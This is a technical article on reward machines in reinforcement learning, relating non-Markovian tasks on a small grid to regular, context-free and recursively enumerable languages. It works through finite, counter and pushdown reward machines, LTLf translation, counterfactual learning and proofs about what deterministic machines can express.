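# Regular, context-free and recursively enumerable tasks in reinforcement learning

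## Tasks as sets of histories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The rule that assigns those rewards in effect defines the task. In the textbook version, the reward depends only on the latest step: where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. Many ordinary instructions also depend on earlier steps. Under "Fetch the coffee, then bring it to the office", the agent earns a reward for reaching the office only if it picked up the coffee earlier.

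A common remedy is to run a small abstract machine beside the agent. The machine reads the events of the episode, stores what the reward depends on and outputs the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a machine with finitely many states. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to it, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead. Each kind of machine can reward a certain class of tasks. Computer scientists have used these classes since the 1950s to sort sets of symbol sequences by the memory needed to recognise them.

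### Agent, environment and trace

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and pays a reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend on the latest step alone, whatever route the agent took to get there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses $a$ in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes late rewards worth less than early ones. In symbols, an MDP is a tuple $\langle S, Act, p, r, \gamma \rangle$ of states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount, and an optimal policy maximises

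$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, 0.81 on the third and about 0.66 on the fifth.

The running example is a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the middle of the top row and can move up, down, left or right (u, d, l, r). A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is.

```
A   start   B
.     .     .
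.     .     C
```

Few of the agent's steps matter to any given task, so a labelling function $L$ maps each step $(s,a,s')$ to an event from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, or to a blank if nothing relevant happened. In the grid, entering cell A from another cell produces the event A, and likewise for B and C. The trace is the sequence of events that a run produces, with the blanks left out. An agent that moves left, right and right again enters A, returns to the start and enters B, so its trace is AB. Toro Icarte and colleagues let $L$ return a set of facts that hold at that step, whereas Varricchione and colleagues' general definition uses a single symbol. The choice makes no difference, because a set of facts can be treated as one symbol.

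### Why the current state is not enough

An agent starts between two cells, A on its left and B on its right, with the instruction "visit A, then B". Moving left, right, right carries out the instruction, but moving right immediately does not. Both runs end with the same step, a move right from the start cell into B. A Markovian reward $r(s,a,s')$ assigns one number to that step, so it gives the same reward for it in both runs. The instruction requires a non-Markovian reward, meaning one that depends on the history.

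The policy has the same problem as the reward. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current cell must always leave the start cell in the same direction. If it goes left to reach A, it cannot return through the start cell to reach B, so it must go around through the middle row, for a total of five steps. A policy that also depends on whether the agent has visited A needs only three. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted returns are 0.66 and 0.81, respectively.

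A weaker demand is that a reward make the right behaviour optimal, even if it does not single out the successful runs. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this demand in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They define tasks separately from the rewards that express them, and ask whether some Markovian reward ranks policies, or runs of fixed length, as the task requires. For every type of task they considered, there are some tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

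One counterexample from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions. Suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does, and is told to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies comply. If a Markovian reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, since an optimal policy acts optimally in every state it reaches. Using the same action twice is then also optimal, which violates the instruction. Such cases are not rare, at least in toy environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting included sets that no Markovian reward could express.

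Letting the reward depend on the entire history removes the obstacle, but an agent that treats each history as a separate situation will hardly ever see the same one twice. Ten moves in the grid allow $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ different action sequences. It helps that most tasks depend on very little of the history.

### Task languages

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* defines an alphabet as a finite set of symbols, a string as a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language as any set of strings. The set of all strings over an alphabet $\Sigma$ is written $\Sigma^*$. A task language is a set $T \subseteq \Sigma^*$ of traces that count as achieving the task, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when its trace enters $T$.

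This definition doesn't cover everything one might want from an agent. Graded success is easy to add by using one language for each size of reward. Noisy rewards are harder to add, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) had to change the machine itself to allow for them. The definition can't express an instruction to avoid risk, because such an instruction concerns how likely the various traces are, and no single trace complies with it or violates it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies risk-sensitive tasks and two other kinds, and derives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express them.

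Five tasks on the grid will recur.

1. *A then B.* The agent visits A and afterwards B. Any other events may come in between, so $T_1 = \{B,C\}^* A \{A,C\}^* B$, where the star means "any number of these, in any order".
2. *Matching visits.* The agent visits A some number of times, then B once, then C as often as it visited A: $T_2 = \{A^N B C^N : N \geq 1\}$.
3. *Treasure and back.* The agent finds a treasure, here in cell C, and returns to the start by the same path in reverse. The events are the moves themselves, plus t for taking the treasure and x for leaving the grid, both of which are separate actions. The trace ddrtluux succeeds. Varricchione and colleagues describe the language by a grammar: a successful trace is $P\,x$, where $P$ is either t or one of uPd, dPu, lPr and rPl.
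4. *Three equal counts.* The agent visits A, then B, then C, each $N$ times: $T_4 = \{A^N B^N C^N : N \geq 1\}$. Bester and colleagues trained agents on an office errand with this pattern, in which the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each addressee and delivers the lot.
5. *Halting program.* Visits to A and B spell out the zeros and ones of a computer program, and a visit to C ends the text. The task is complete if the program, once started, eventually stops.

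In the two counting tasks, an agent free to choose $N$ would pick 1, which takes hardly any memory, so the environment has to set $N$. Bester and colleagues, whose letter grid is the model for the matching-visits task, describe $N$ as uniformly distributed over the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists. Varricchione and colleagues describe the same environment with a coin flip at each visit to A, which does give a valid distribution. In the grid here, B starts shut, and each visit to A opens it with probability ½. The chance that B opens at exactly the $n$th visit is $2^{-n}$, so $N$ can exceed any fixed bound. The environment still has only 18 states, since the agent can be in any of nine cells with B open or shut.

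### A ladder of memory

The simplest recogniser is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, accepting states $F$ and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol read. It accepts a string if reading the string takes it from $q_0$ to a state in $F$. Giving the automaton increasingly powerful storage produces the Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky. The table follows *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) and places each grid task in the lowest class that contains it.

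| Class of languages | Storage beyond the finite states | Grid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | None | A then B |
| Context-free | One stack, with only the top symbol accessible | Matching visits; treasure and back |
| Context-sensitive | A tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input | Three equal counts |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape (a Turing machine) | Halting program |

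Each class contains all the tasks in the classes listed above it, plus others. "A then B" requires remembering one fact. Matching the number of visits to A and B requires a count with no upper limit, which a stack can store as one token for each A. A stack cannot check three equal counts, because checking the Bs against the tokens uses them up. Counter machines do not correspond to a single class. A machine with one counter is weaker than one with a stack, while a machine with two counters is as powerful as one with an unlimited tape, provided that it can make silent transitions, which are moves made without reading an event while the environment stays unchanged.

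Most languages are not recursively enumerable. Programs are finite texts, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but by Cantor's diagonal argument no such list can include every subset of $\Sigma^*$. Bester and colleagues write that their automata can model reward functions expressible in any formal language, but this should be read as "any recursively enumerable language", the class they name elsewhere in the same paper.

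Machines at each level of the ladder can be deterministic or nondeterministic. A deterministic machine has at most one possible move at any point, while a nondeterministic one may have several and accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Nondeterminism does not let finite automata accept any more sets of strings, because a deterministic automaton can keep track of all the states that a nondeterministic one might be in. However, the deterministic automaton may need $2^n$ states to replace $n$. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, warn that a reward machine compiled from a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

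Among machines with a stack, deterministic ones recognise fewer languages than nondeterministic ones. To recognise a palindrome, a machine can push the first half onto the stack and compare the second half with it, but it has to switch from pushing to comparing at the middle. A nondeterministic machine can guess where the middle is, while a deterministic one needs a marker. In the treasure task the event t is that marker, so the language is deterministic context-free. A reward machine cannot rely on guesses because it has to reward the agent during the episode, before anyone knows which guess was right. The definition by Varricchione and colleagues therefore admits only deterministic machines, so the relevant class is narrower than the "context free languages" that Alechina and Logan mention in their summary of it.

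At the upper end, the important distinction is between decidable and recursively enumerable languages. A language is decidable if some program correctly answers yes or no for every string. It is recursively enumerable if some program halts with a yes on exactly the strings in the language and may run forever on the rest. The name comes from an equivalent definition, that some program can list the language's members one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of the valid formulas of first-order logic, which a program can list by going through all strings of characters in order of length, checking which are proofs, and writing down what each one proves.

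All context-sensitive languages are decidable, so the first four grid tasks are too. The halting-program task is only recursively enumerable. One can check whether a program halts within $t$ steps by running it for $t$ steps, and trying $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ in turn will confirm every program that halts. However, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose that a program H could decide whether any program halts when run on its own text. Then one could write a program D that runs H on its input and halts exactly when H outputs "does not halt". Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not, so H cannot exist. Considering only programs that run on their own text loses no generality, since one can write the input into the program. An agent that spells out a program and steps onto C will therefore eventually receive any reward it has earned, but it may never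 learn that no reward is coming.

### Pairing the environment with the machine

Call everything a machine has in memory at one moment its configuration $\kappa$: the current state together with the contents of the stack or the values of the counters. Write $\delta(\kappa,\sigma)$ for the configuration that a deterministic machine reaches from $\kappa$ after it reads the event $\sigma$ and completes any silent transitions that follow. A blank changes nothing. The product process is the decision process whose states are pairs $(s,\kappa)$, with transition probabilities

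$$p'\big((s',\kappa') \mid (s,\kappa), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } \kappa' = \delta\big(\kappa, L(s,a,s')\big), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and with the machine's output as the reward. Once the machine has reached a final state, its configuration no longer changes and the reward is zero.

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine is deterministic. The probabilities of the next pair and reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the action, so the process is Markovian again. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this for finite machines, Bester and colleagues for counters, and Varricchione and colleagues for a stack. The formula assumes that silent transitions eventually end. In the halting-program task they may not, and then the product process has no next state.

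For "A then B", three configurations are enough (no A yet, A visited, done), so the product has $9 \times 3 = 27$ states. The start cell occurs once with "no A yet", where the agent should go left, and once with "A visited", where it should go right, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can take the three-step route. For matching visits, the configuration includes a count with no upper limit, so the product is infinite. Ending each episode after 100 steps would cap the count at 100, and the count would then multiply the number of states by at most 101.

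We can ask four questions about each class of tasks. The first is whether a machine of the given kind can express the task at all. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025), for example, starts from the limitation that finite reward machines cannot count. The second is whether a program can decide, from a description of the environment and the machine, if any policy achieves the task. This differs from deciding whether a given trace is a success. In the halting-program task, no procedure can judge every trace, but an agent can still succeed by spelling out a trivial program that stops at once. The third is how large an optimal policy is, measured by the number of pairs $(s,\kappa)$ it has to distinguish. The fourth is whether an agent that does not know the transition probabilities can find a nearly optimal policy from a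 number of samples that one can state in advance.

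## Regular tasks and reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. Its only memory is its current state, which is enough for regular tasks but no others.

### Definition and a sample run

Most papers use what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. It consists of finitely many working states $U$, one of which, $u_0$, is the starting state, a separate set $F$ of final states, and two functions:

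$$\delta_u : U \times \Sigma \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r : U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}.$$

Given the current state and an event, $\delta_u$ determines the next state and $\delta_r$ the reward. In the grid, a blank leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. Conventions vary a little. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, attaches the reward to the pair of old and new states, and uses one accepting and one rejecting state.

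For "A then B", two working states and one final state $f$ are enough. The event A moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and B moves it from $u_1$ to $f$ and pays 1. Every other event leaves the state unchanged and pays 0. Suppose the agent goes right, left, left, right, right:

| Move | Event | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to B | B | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| B to start | blank | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
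| Start to A | A | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| A to start | blank | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| Start to B | B | $u_1$ | $f$ | 1 |

The first and last moves are the same step in the environment, but they earn different rewards. The agent makes no decisions in $f$, so a policy needs an action for only $|S| \times |U| = 9 \times 2 = 18$ of the product's 27 states.

In the general version of the definition, each machine state selects a reward function, so $\delta_r$ maps $U$ to functions from $S \times Act \times S$ to $\mathbb{R}$. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed this version for a simulated running robot that receives a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints. The force varies continuously, so it cannot be recorded with a finite alphabet of events. An ordinary Markovian reward $r(s,a,s')$ is the case with a single state $u_0$, no final states and $\delta_r(u_0) = r$, so the product of the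 machine and the environment is no larger than the environment.

### Translating formulas into machines

Writing out $\delta_u$ by hand is laborious for long tasks. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, therefore propose reward machines as a common format into which software can translate more readable notations. One of these is the regular expression, the notation with stars that defined "A then B" above. Another is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". The formula "next $\varphi$" is true if there is a next event and $\varphi$ holds from there, and "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ holds now or later and $\varphi$ holds at every event before that. With "last" as shorthand for "there is no next event", the task "A then B" becomes

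$$\neg A \ \text{ until } \ \big(A \wedge \text{next}\,(\neg B \ \text{ until } \ (B \wedge \text{last}))\big).$$

In words, there is a first A, and the first B after it ends the trace.

The translation takes a list of formulas $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. It first turns each formula $\varphi_i$ into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying $\varphi_i$. It then runs all the automata in parallel, so a state of the reward machine is a tuple with one state from each automaton. At every event, the machine outputs the sum of the $r_i$ whose automata have just moved into an accepting state. These are the rewards for the formulas that the trace so far satisfies, as the list prescribes.

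The formula needs "last" because it would otherwise remain true after the agent reached B, and the machine would give the reward again at every later event. Camacho and colleagues include a similar clause in their formula for a coffee-delivery task.

If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the reward machine has at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states, and it can have fewer. For example, running a three-state machine for "A then B" in parallel with one for "B then C" gives nine combinations of states, but only eight can occur, because an agent that has finished the first task has already visited B.

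Single formulas can also produce large automata. In one example from Camacho and colleagues, the agent must collect wood and iron in either order and then use a factory. The machine needs four states to record which materials the agent has, plus a final state. With ten materials, the formula grows from two parts to ten, but the machine grows from five states to $2^{10} + 1 = 1{,}025$. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that the automata are often quite small in practice, despite the doubly exponential worst case.

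### An even number of visits

LTLf cannot express every regular task. Umili and colleagues state that it expresses only the star-free languages, which can be built from finite sets of strings by union, concatenation and complement, without the star. "A then B" is star-free even though its definition above uses stars, because $\{B,C\}^*$ is the complement of "contains an A".

"Visit A an even number of times" is regular but not star-free. A finite automaton needs two states for it, even and odd, and switches between them at each A. To see that no LTLf formula will do, consider the traces $A^n$ that consist of $n$ visits to A and nothing else. If a formula contains $k$ "next" operators, its truth value is the same on all $A^n$ with $n > k$. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

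- A single event symbol has the same value on every non-empty $A^n$, and "and", "or" and "not" preserve the property.
- "Next $\varphi$" holds on $A^n$ if and only if $\varphi$ holds on $A^{n-1}$. Since $\varphi$ has at most $k-1$ "next" operators, its value is constant for $n - 1 > k - 1$.
- For "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", both parts have constant values once $n > k$. If $\psi$ is true, so is the whole formula. If both are false, it is false. If only $\varphi$ is true, the formula has the same value on $A^n$ as on $A^{n-1}$, and stepping down shows that this is its value on $A^k$, whatever $n$ was.

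So the formula cannot tell $A^{k+1}$ from $A^{k+2}$, one of which has an even number of visits.

Richer logics can express the regular tasks that LTLf cannot. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) allows regular expressions inside formulas, so it can require that the whole trace match $(\bar{A}^* A \bar{A}^* A)^* \bar{A}^*$, where $\bar{A}$ is any event except A. Camacho and colleagues also list LTL-RE, which has the same expressive power and a friendlier syntax. Sometimes LTLf is enough if the labelling function changes. For example, if each visit to A flips a light switch and the task is to leave the light off, that goal is easy to write in LTLf once there is an event for whether the light is on.

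These results concern finite traces. For infinite runs, *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that temporal logic and reward machines can each express objectives that the other cannot.

### History equivalence

It would be useful to have a test for regularity that does not depend on any notation. Call two traces $x$ and $y$ equivalent for a task $T$, written $x \sim_T y$, if every continuation completes the task from both or from neither:

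$$x \sim_T y \iff \text{for all } z \in \Sigma^*: \ (xz \in T \iff yz \in T).$$

The continuation $z$ may be empty. A machine for $T$ can be in the same state after any two equivalent histories. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, $T$ is regular if and only if this relation divides the traces into finitely many classes. The number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for $T$.

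If an automaton for $T$ reaches the same state after $x$ and after $y$, it treats all continuations alike, so $x \sim_T y$. An automaton with $n$ states therefore implies at most $n$ classes. Conversely, the classes can serve as the states of an automaton that starts in the class of the empty trace, moves from the class of $x$ to the class of $x\sigma$ on event $\sigma$, and accepts in the class of $x$ if $x \in T$. The move does not depend on the choice of $x$ within its class, because $x \sim_T y$ implies $x\sigma \sim_T y\sigma$.

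The task "A then B" has four classes of histories: no A yet, A but no B since, just completed, and continued after completion. The reward machine merges the last two into the state $f$, because it gives the reward on the transition into $f$ and then stops.

### Counting with and without a limit

The matching-visits task, $T_2 = \{A^N B C^N : N \geq 1\}$, is not regular. The continuation $BC^i$ completes the task after $A^i$ but not after $A^j$ for any other $j$, so no two of the traces $A, AA, AAA, \dots$ are equivalent, and there are infinitely many classes. A reward machine with ten states, for example, must be in the same state after two of the traces $A^1, \dots, A^{11}$, say $A^i$ and $A^j$. It then gives the same final reward for $A^i B C^i$ and $A^j B C^i$, although only the first is a success. All these traces can occur in the grid, where the number of visits needed to open B has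 no upper limit.

Now cap $N$ at some number $K$. The task has only $K$ successful traces left, and every finite language is regular. Its classes are:

- nothing has happened yet (1 class);
- the agent has visited A between 1 and $K$ times ($K$ classes);
- the agent has visited B and still owes between 1 and $K$ visits to C ($K$ classes);
- the task is complete (1 class);
- the task has failed (1 class).

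That makes $2K + 3$ in total, or 23 for $K = 10$ and 203 for $K = 100$. A cap of 10 is enough for most episodes in the grid. If the agent heads for B as soon as it opens, $N$ exceeds 10 with probability $2^{-10}$, or less than one episode in a thousand.

Bester and colleagues compared their counter machines with reward machines on a close variant of this task, using a separate reward machine for each value of $N$. This is an inefficient way to emulate a counter. On the grid task, separate machines for $N = 1$ to 10 would have 140 classes in total, while a single machine with 23 classes handles all ten values.

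A reward machine can count to any fixed number. For example, "visit A five times" takes six states. It can also count in cycles, as in the even-visits task, and a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for each visit to A produces an undiscounted return equal to the number of visits. It cannot store a number that has no upper limit and compare it with something later. The literature often overstates this limitation. Toro Icarte and colleagues give "counting how many times a state has been reached" as an example of something reward machines cannot express, and Bester and colleagues repeat the point. Toro Icarte and colleagues correctly state the general criterion, which is that the reward may distinguish histories only by which of finitely many regular expressions they match.

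### Learning for every machine state at once

Because the product process is an MDP, standard learning algorithms apply to it. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $q(s,u,a)$ of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in the pair $(s,u)$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a step to $(s',u')$ with reward $r$, it updates

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a)\Big],$$

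where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. If the episode has ended, the term with the maximum is zero.

This wastes information, since the designer knows $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ and can compute the next machine state and reward that the same step would have produced from any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does this computation for every $\bar{u} \in U$ after each step and uses the results to update $q(s,\bar{u},a)$.

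Suppose all estimates in the grid start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent's first move is right, into B. The machine is in $u_0$, so the reward is 0 and ordinary Q-learning changes no estimates. CRM also makes an update for $u_1$, where the same step would have given a reward of 1, and this raises $q(\text{start}, u_1, \text{right})$ to 0.5. The agent has learned about the second half of the task before doing the first. When it later visits A and steps back to the start, the estimate for that step rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, even though the agent has never completed the task.

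The invented experiences are accurate because the environment's transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ do not depend on the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often. CRM requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps chosen by a different policy, and it performs $|U|$ updates per step instead of one. An earlier version, QRM, keeps a separate table for each machine state and is identical to CRM in the tabular case. With neural networks, QRM trains one small network per machine state, while CRM trains a single larger one.

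Counterfactual updates help most when the agent can make progress on one stage while attempting another. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed two tasks for the running robot to show this. In the first, the robot runs back and forth between two points, so a failed attempt to reach one point may be good practice for reaching the other, and CRM did far better than the alternatives. In the second, the robot passes a series of markers and is rewarded only at the end. If it never gets that far, none of its steps earns a reward from any machine state, and CRM helped only slightly and inconsistently.

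### Symbolic, first-order and hierarchical machines

Several later formats make reward machines shorter or easier to write. None of them adds memory without a fixed limit.

Someone has to program the labelling function for each environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces it with guards on the machine's transitions. A guard is a formula about the environment's state, such as "$x = 1$ and $y = 3$" for cell A. The machine has a finite state set $Q$, and the agent learns on $S \times Q$ with the same kind of counterfactual update and convergence proof. Since a machine has only finitely many guards, a labelling function that returns the guards that hold could turn it into an ordinary reward machine for the same task. In the experiments, the new methods matched the results of existing reward-machine methods.

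Krug and Neider argue that reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks without a suitable labelling function. This is true of simple reward machines, the kind they consider, but not of the general version, in which a single state can output any $r(s,a,s')$. The guards in their own symbolic machines are limited to testing the state that the agent has just reached. In the grid, an agent that bumps into the wall at A stays there, which does not count as a new visit. To track whether the number of visits is even or odd, a symbolic machine must therefore also record whether the agent was already in A, so it needs four states instead of two. An earlier proposal by Zhou and Li has the same name, but its guards can depend on the entire trajectory, so it is not confined to regular tasks.

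First-order reward machines handle tasks about groups of objects. If a map has $n$ yellow checkpoints, an ordinary reward machine for the task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal" needs a state for each of the $2^n$ sets of checkpoints that the agent may have visited. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) replaces these states with a single transition labelled "for all $X$, yellow($X$)". To evaluate this label, the machine keeps a buffer of everything observed since it entered its current state.

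Although the buffer can grow without limit, the "for all" condition depends only on which checkpoints are in it, not on how often or in what order the agent saw them. All other conditions concern the latest observation. So $n$ yes-or-no indicators are enough to replace the buffer, and Ardon and colleagues add these indicators to the state that the agent sees. With six checkpoints, the agent still has to distinguish $2^6 = 64$ situations per cell. Ardon and colleagues describe the gain as expressivity, but for any fixed set of objects the tasks remain regular. The practical advantage is that the formula does not mention the number of checkpoints. A machine learned with two checkpoints could be reused with four and six, where the agent learned much faster than from scratch.

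In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one reward machine call another like a subroutine. A call stack records where to resume after each call. The hierarchy may not contain circular calls, so each machine appears on the stack at most once. The stack therefore can't be higher than the number of machines, and only finitely many stacks are possible. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat reward machine.

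The size of the flat machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy. For example, if $M_1$ waits for one visit to A and each higher $M_i$ calls $M_{i-1}$ twice, then $M_{11}$ waits for $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ visits. The hierarchy has 32 states in total, two in $M_1$ and three in each of the others, whereas a flat machine needs 1,025.

The ban on circular calls keeps these tasks regular. Without it, a routine for the treasure task could handle a move up by calling itself and then requiring a move down. Each step of the outward path would add another call, so the stack would grow with the length of the path.

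## Context-free tasks and machines with a stack

In the treasure task, the agent must return by the path it took, however long it was. A pushdown reward machine can reward this because it adds a stack of unlimited height to the finite set of states.

### The pushdown reward machine

To the parts of an ordinary reward machine, Varricchione and colleagues add a finite stack alphabet $\Gamma$ and a symbol $Z \in \Gamma$ that is on the stack at the start. The two functions now take the symbol $z$ on top of the stack as a third argument:

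$$\delta_u(u,\sigma,z) = (u',\zeta), \qquad \delta_r(u,\sigma,z) = r.$$

When the machine is in state $u$ with $z$ on top of the stack, the event $\sigma$ makes it replace $z$ with the string $\zeta$, go to state $u'$ and output the reward $r$. We write the top of the stack on the left, so replacing $z$ with $az$ pushes $a$, and replacing $z$ with the empty string pops it. One transition can push many symbols but pop only one. If $\sigma$ is the empty string, the transition is silent.

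The machine must be deterministic. Varricchione and colleagues require that if a silent transition exists for a state $u$ and top symbol $z$, no transition for the same $u$ and $z$ reads an event, so silent moves never compete with moves that read an event. This leaves a small gap, because their definition also allows transitions that ignore the stack, and one of these could conflict with a transition for the symbol on top. Guha, Jecker and colleagues (2021), in *A Bit of Nondeterminism Makes Pushdown Automata Expressive and Succinct*, avoid this by making every transition depend on the top symbol and allowing at most one transition for each combination of state, top symbol and event.

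Each sequence of silent transitions must also end, or the product process has no next state. For a machine with a stack, a program can check this in advance. *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (Löding, 2014) describes how to find every pair of state and top symbol from which silent transitions lead back to the same pair without removing that symbol, and redirect those pairs to a failure state. No such check exists for machines with an unlimited tape, since it would solve the halting problem.

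### Retracing a path

A machine for the treasure task needs two working states, $u_0$ for the way out and $u_1$ for the way back, and two final states, $f$ for success and $g$ for failure. The symbol $\bar a$ denotes the direction opposite to $a$.

| State | Event | Top symbol | Replaced by | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | any move $a$ | any $z$ | $az$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | t | any $z$ | $z$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
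| $u_1$ | $\bar a$ | $a$ | nothing | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | x | $Z$ | $Z$ | $f$ | 1 |

Every other combination leads to $g$ with a reward of −1. The machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way out and pops one whenever the agent makes the opposite move on the way back. It accepts x only when the stack contains just $Z$. The trace ddrtluux produces the following run.

| Event | State after | Stack after (top on the left) | Reward |
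|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $u_0$ | Z | |
| d | $u_0$ | d Z | 0 |
| d | $u_0$ | d d Z | 0 |
| r | $u_0$ | r d d Z | 0 |
| t | $u_1$ | r d d Z | 0 |
| l | $u_1$ | d d Z | 0 |
| u | $u_1$ | d Z | 0 |
| u | $u_1$ | Z | 0 |
| x | $f$ | Z | 1 |

In the grammar of this task, a complete trace $S$ is $Px$, and $P$ is either t or another $P$ between two opposite moves. The same trace takes five steps to derive:

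$$S \Rightarrow Px \Rightarrow dPux \Rightarrow ddPuux \Rightarrow ddrPluux \Rightarrow ddrtluux.$$

After the fourth step, the moves to the right of $P$ are luu, which are the opposites of the symbols rdd on the stack.

The agent could also go home from C through B, with the trace ddrtuulx. That route is just as short, but the machine rejects it at the first u because the r on top of the stack requires an l.

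When a wall blocks a move, the label should be blank. Otherwise an agent that tried to move up into a wall at the start would later have to finish its return with a move down, away from the start. Varricchione and colleagues attach t and x to the moves that take the agent to the treasure and the starting point, rather than treating them as separate actions. Their machine gives the reward on the first matching move into the starting point, without testing whether the stack is empty, and has no transition for an outward path that crosses the starting point again. It is correct when the outward path does not cross that point again. The machine above handles all paths because it treats x as a separate action and tests for $Z$.

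No finite reward machine can represent this task. The paths ddr and rdd both lead from the start to C, but the continuation tluux completes the task only after ddr. For any two different outward paths, some continuation likewise completes the task after only one of them. Since outward paths can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many classes of equivalent histories.

A stack returns its contents in reverse order. This suits tasks such as that of a search-and-rescue robot that must retrace a safe route, one of Varricchione and colleagues' examples. No pushdown reward machine can express an instruction to walk the same route a second time in the original direction, because the machine would need the first move first, and that move is at the bottom of the stack. The corresponding language, $\{wtw\}$ for arbitrary strings $w$, is not context-free.

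### What determinism rules out

Pushdown reward machines have to give rewards during the episode, so they cover only the deterministic context-free tasks. These include palindromes of zeros and ones with a marked midpoint, which are the treasure task with two symbols. Without the mark, the palindromes are still context-free, but no deterministic machine with one stack recognises them.

*Separation of Test-Free Propositional Dynamic Logics over Context-Free Languages* (Latte, 2011) gives a short proof. Let $w_0$ be the empty string and $w_{i+1} = w_i\,10^i1\,w_i^R$, where $w_i^R$ is $w_i$ reversed. The next three strings are 11, 1110111 and 111011110011110111. Each string is a palindrome and the beginning of the next, so together they form one infinite string. Suppose a deterministic machine that accepts exactly the palindromes reads this infinite string.

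- There is only one run, and it has to accept at the end of every $w_i$.
- At infinitely many moments in this run, the stack is at a height below which it never falls again. Two of these moments must agree in state and top symbol. If one deletes the events between them, the machine continues exactly as before, because it never looks at anything lower in the stack.
- Pick a block $10^k1$ that first occurs after the deleted piece, and stop the run at an accepted string more than twice as long as everything up to the end of that block. The machine also accepts the shortened version of this string, which should therefore be a palindrome.
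- The end of the shortened string still mirrors the original beginning. If it were a palindrome, its own beginning would have to match the original one. The block would then occur in the original earlier than its first occurrence, which is impossible.

Latte proves the stronger result that the language of palindromes is not a finite union of deterministic context-free languages. A designer therefore cannot solve the problem by running any finite number of pushdown reward machines side by side and giving reward whenever one of them accepts. An event marking the end of the trace would not help either, because a deterministic stack machine that accepts strings followed by a known last symbol can be rebuilt to accept the same strings without it.

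In a second kind of forbidden task, which looks more like an ordinary instruction, the agent visits A some number of times, $N$, and then goes to B. It should get one reward after $N$ visits to B and another after $2N$. A nondeterministic machine could recognise the traces that earn a reward by guessing which of the two counts to check. A deterministic machine has used up its tokens by the first reward, so it cannot count the further visits needed for the second.

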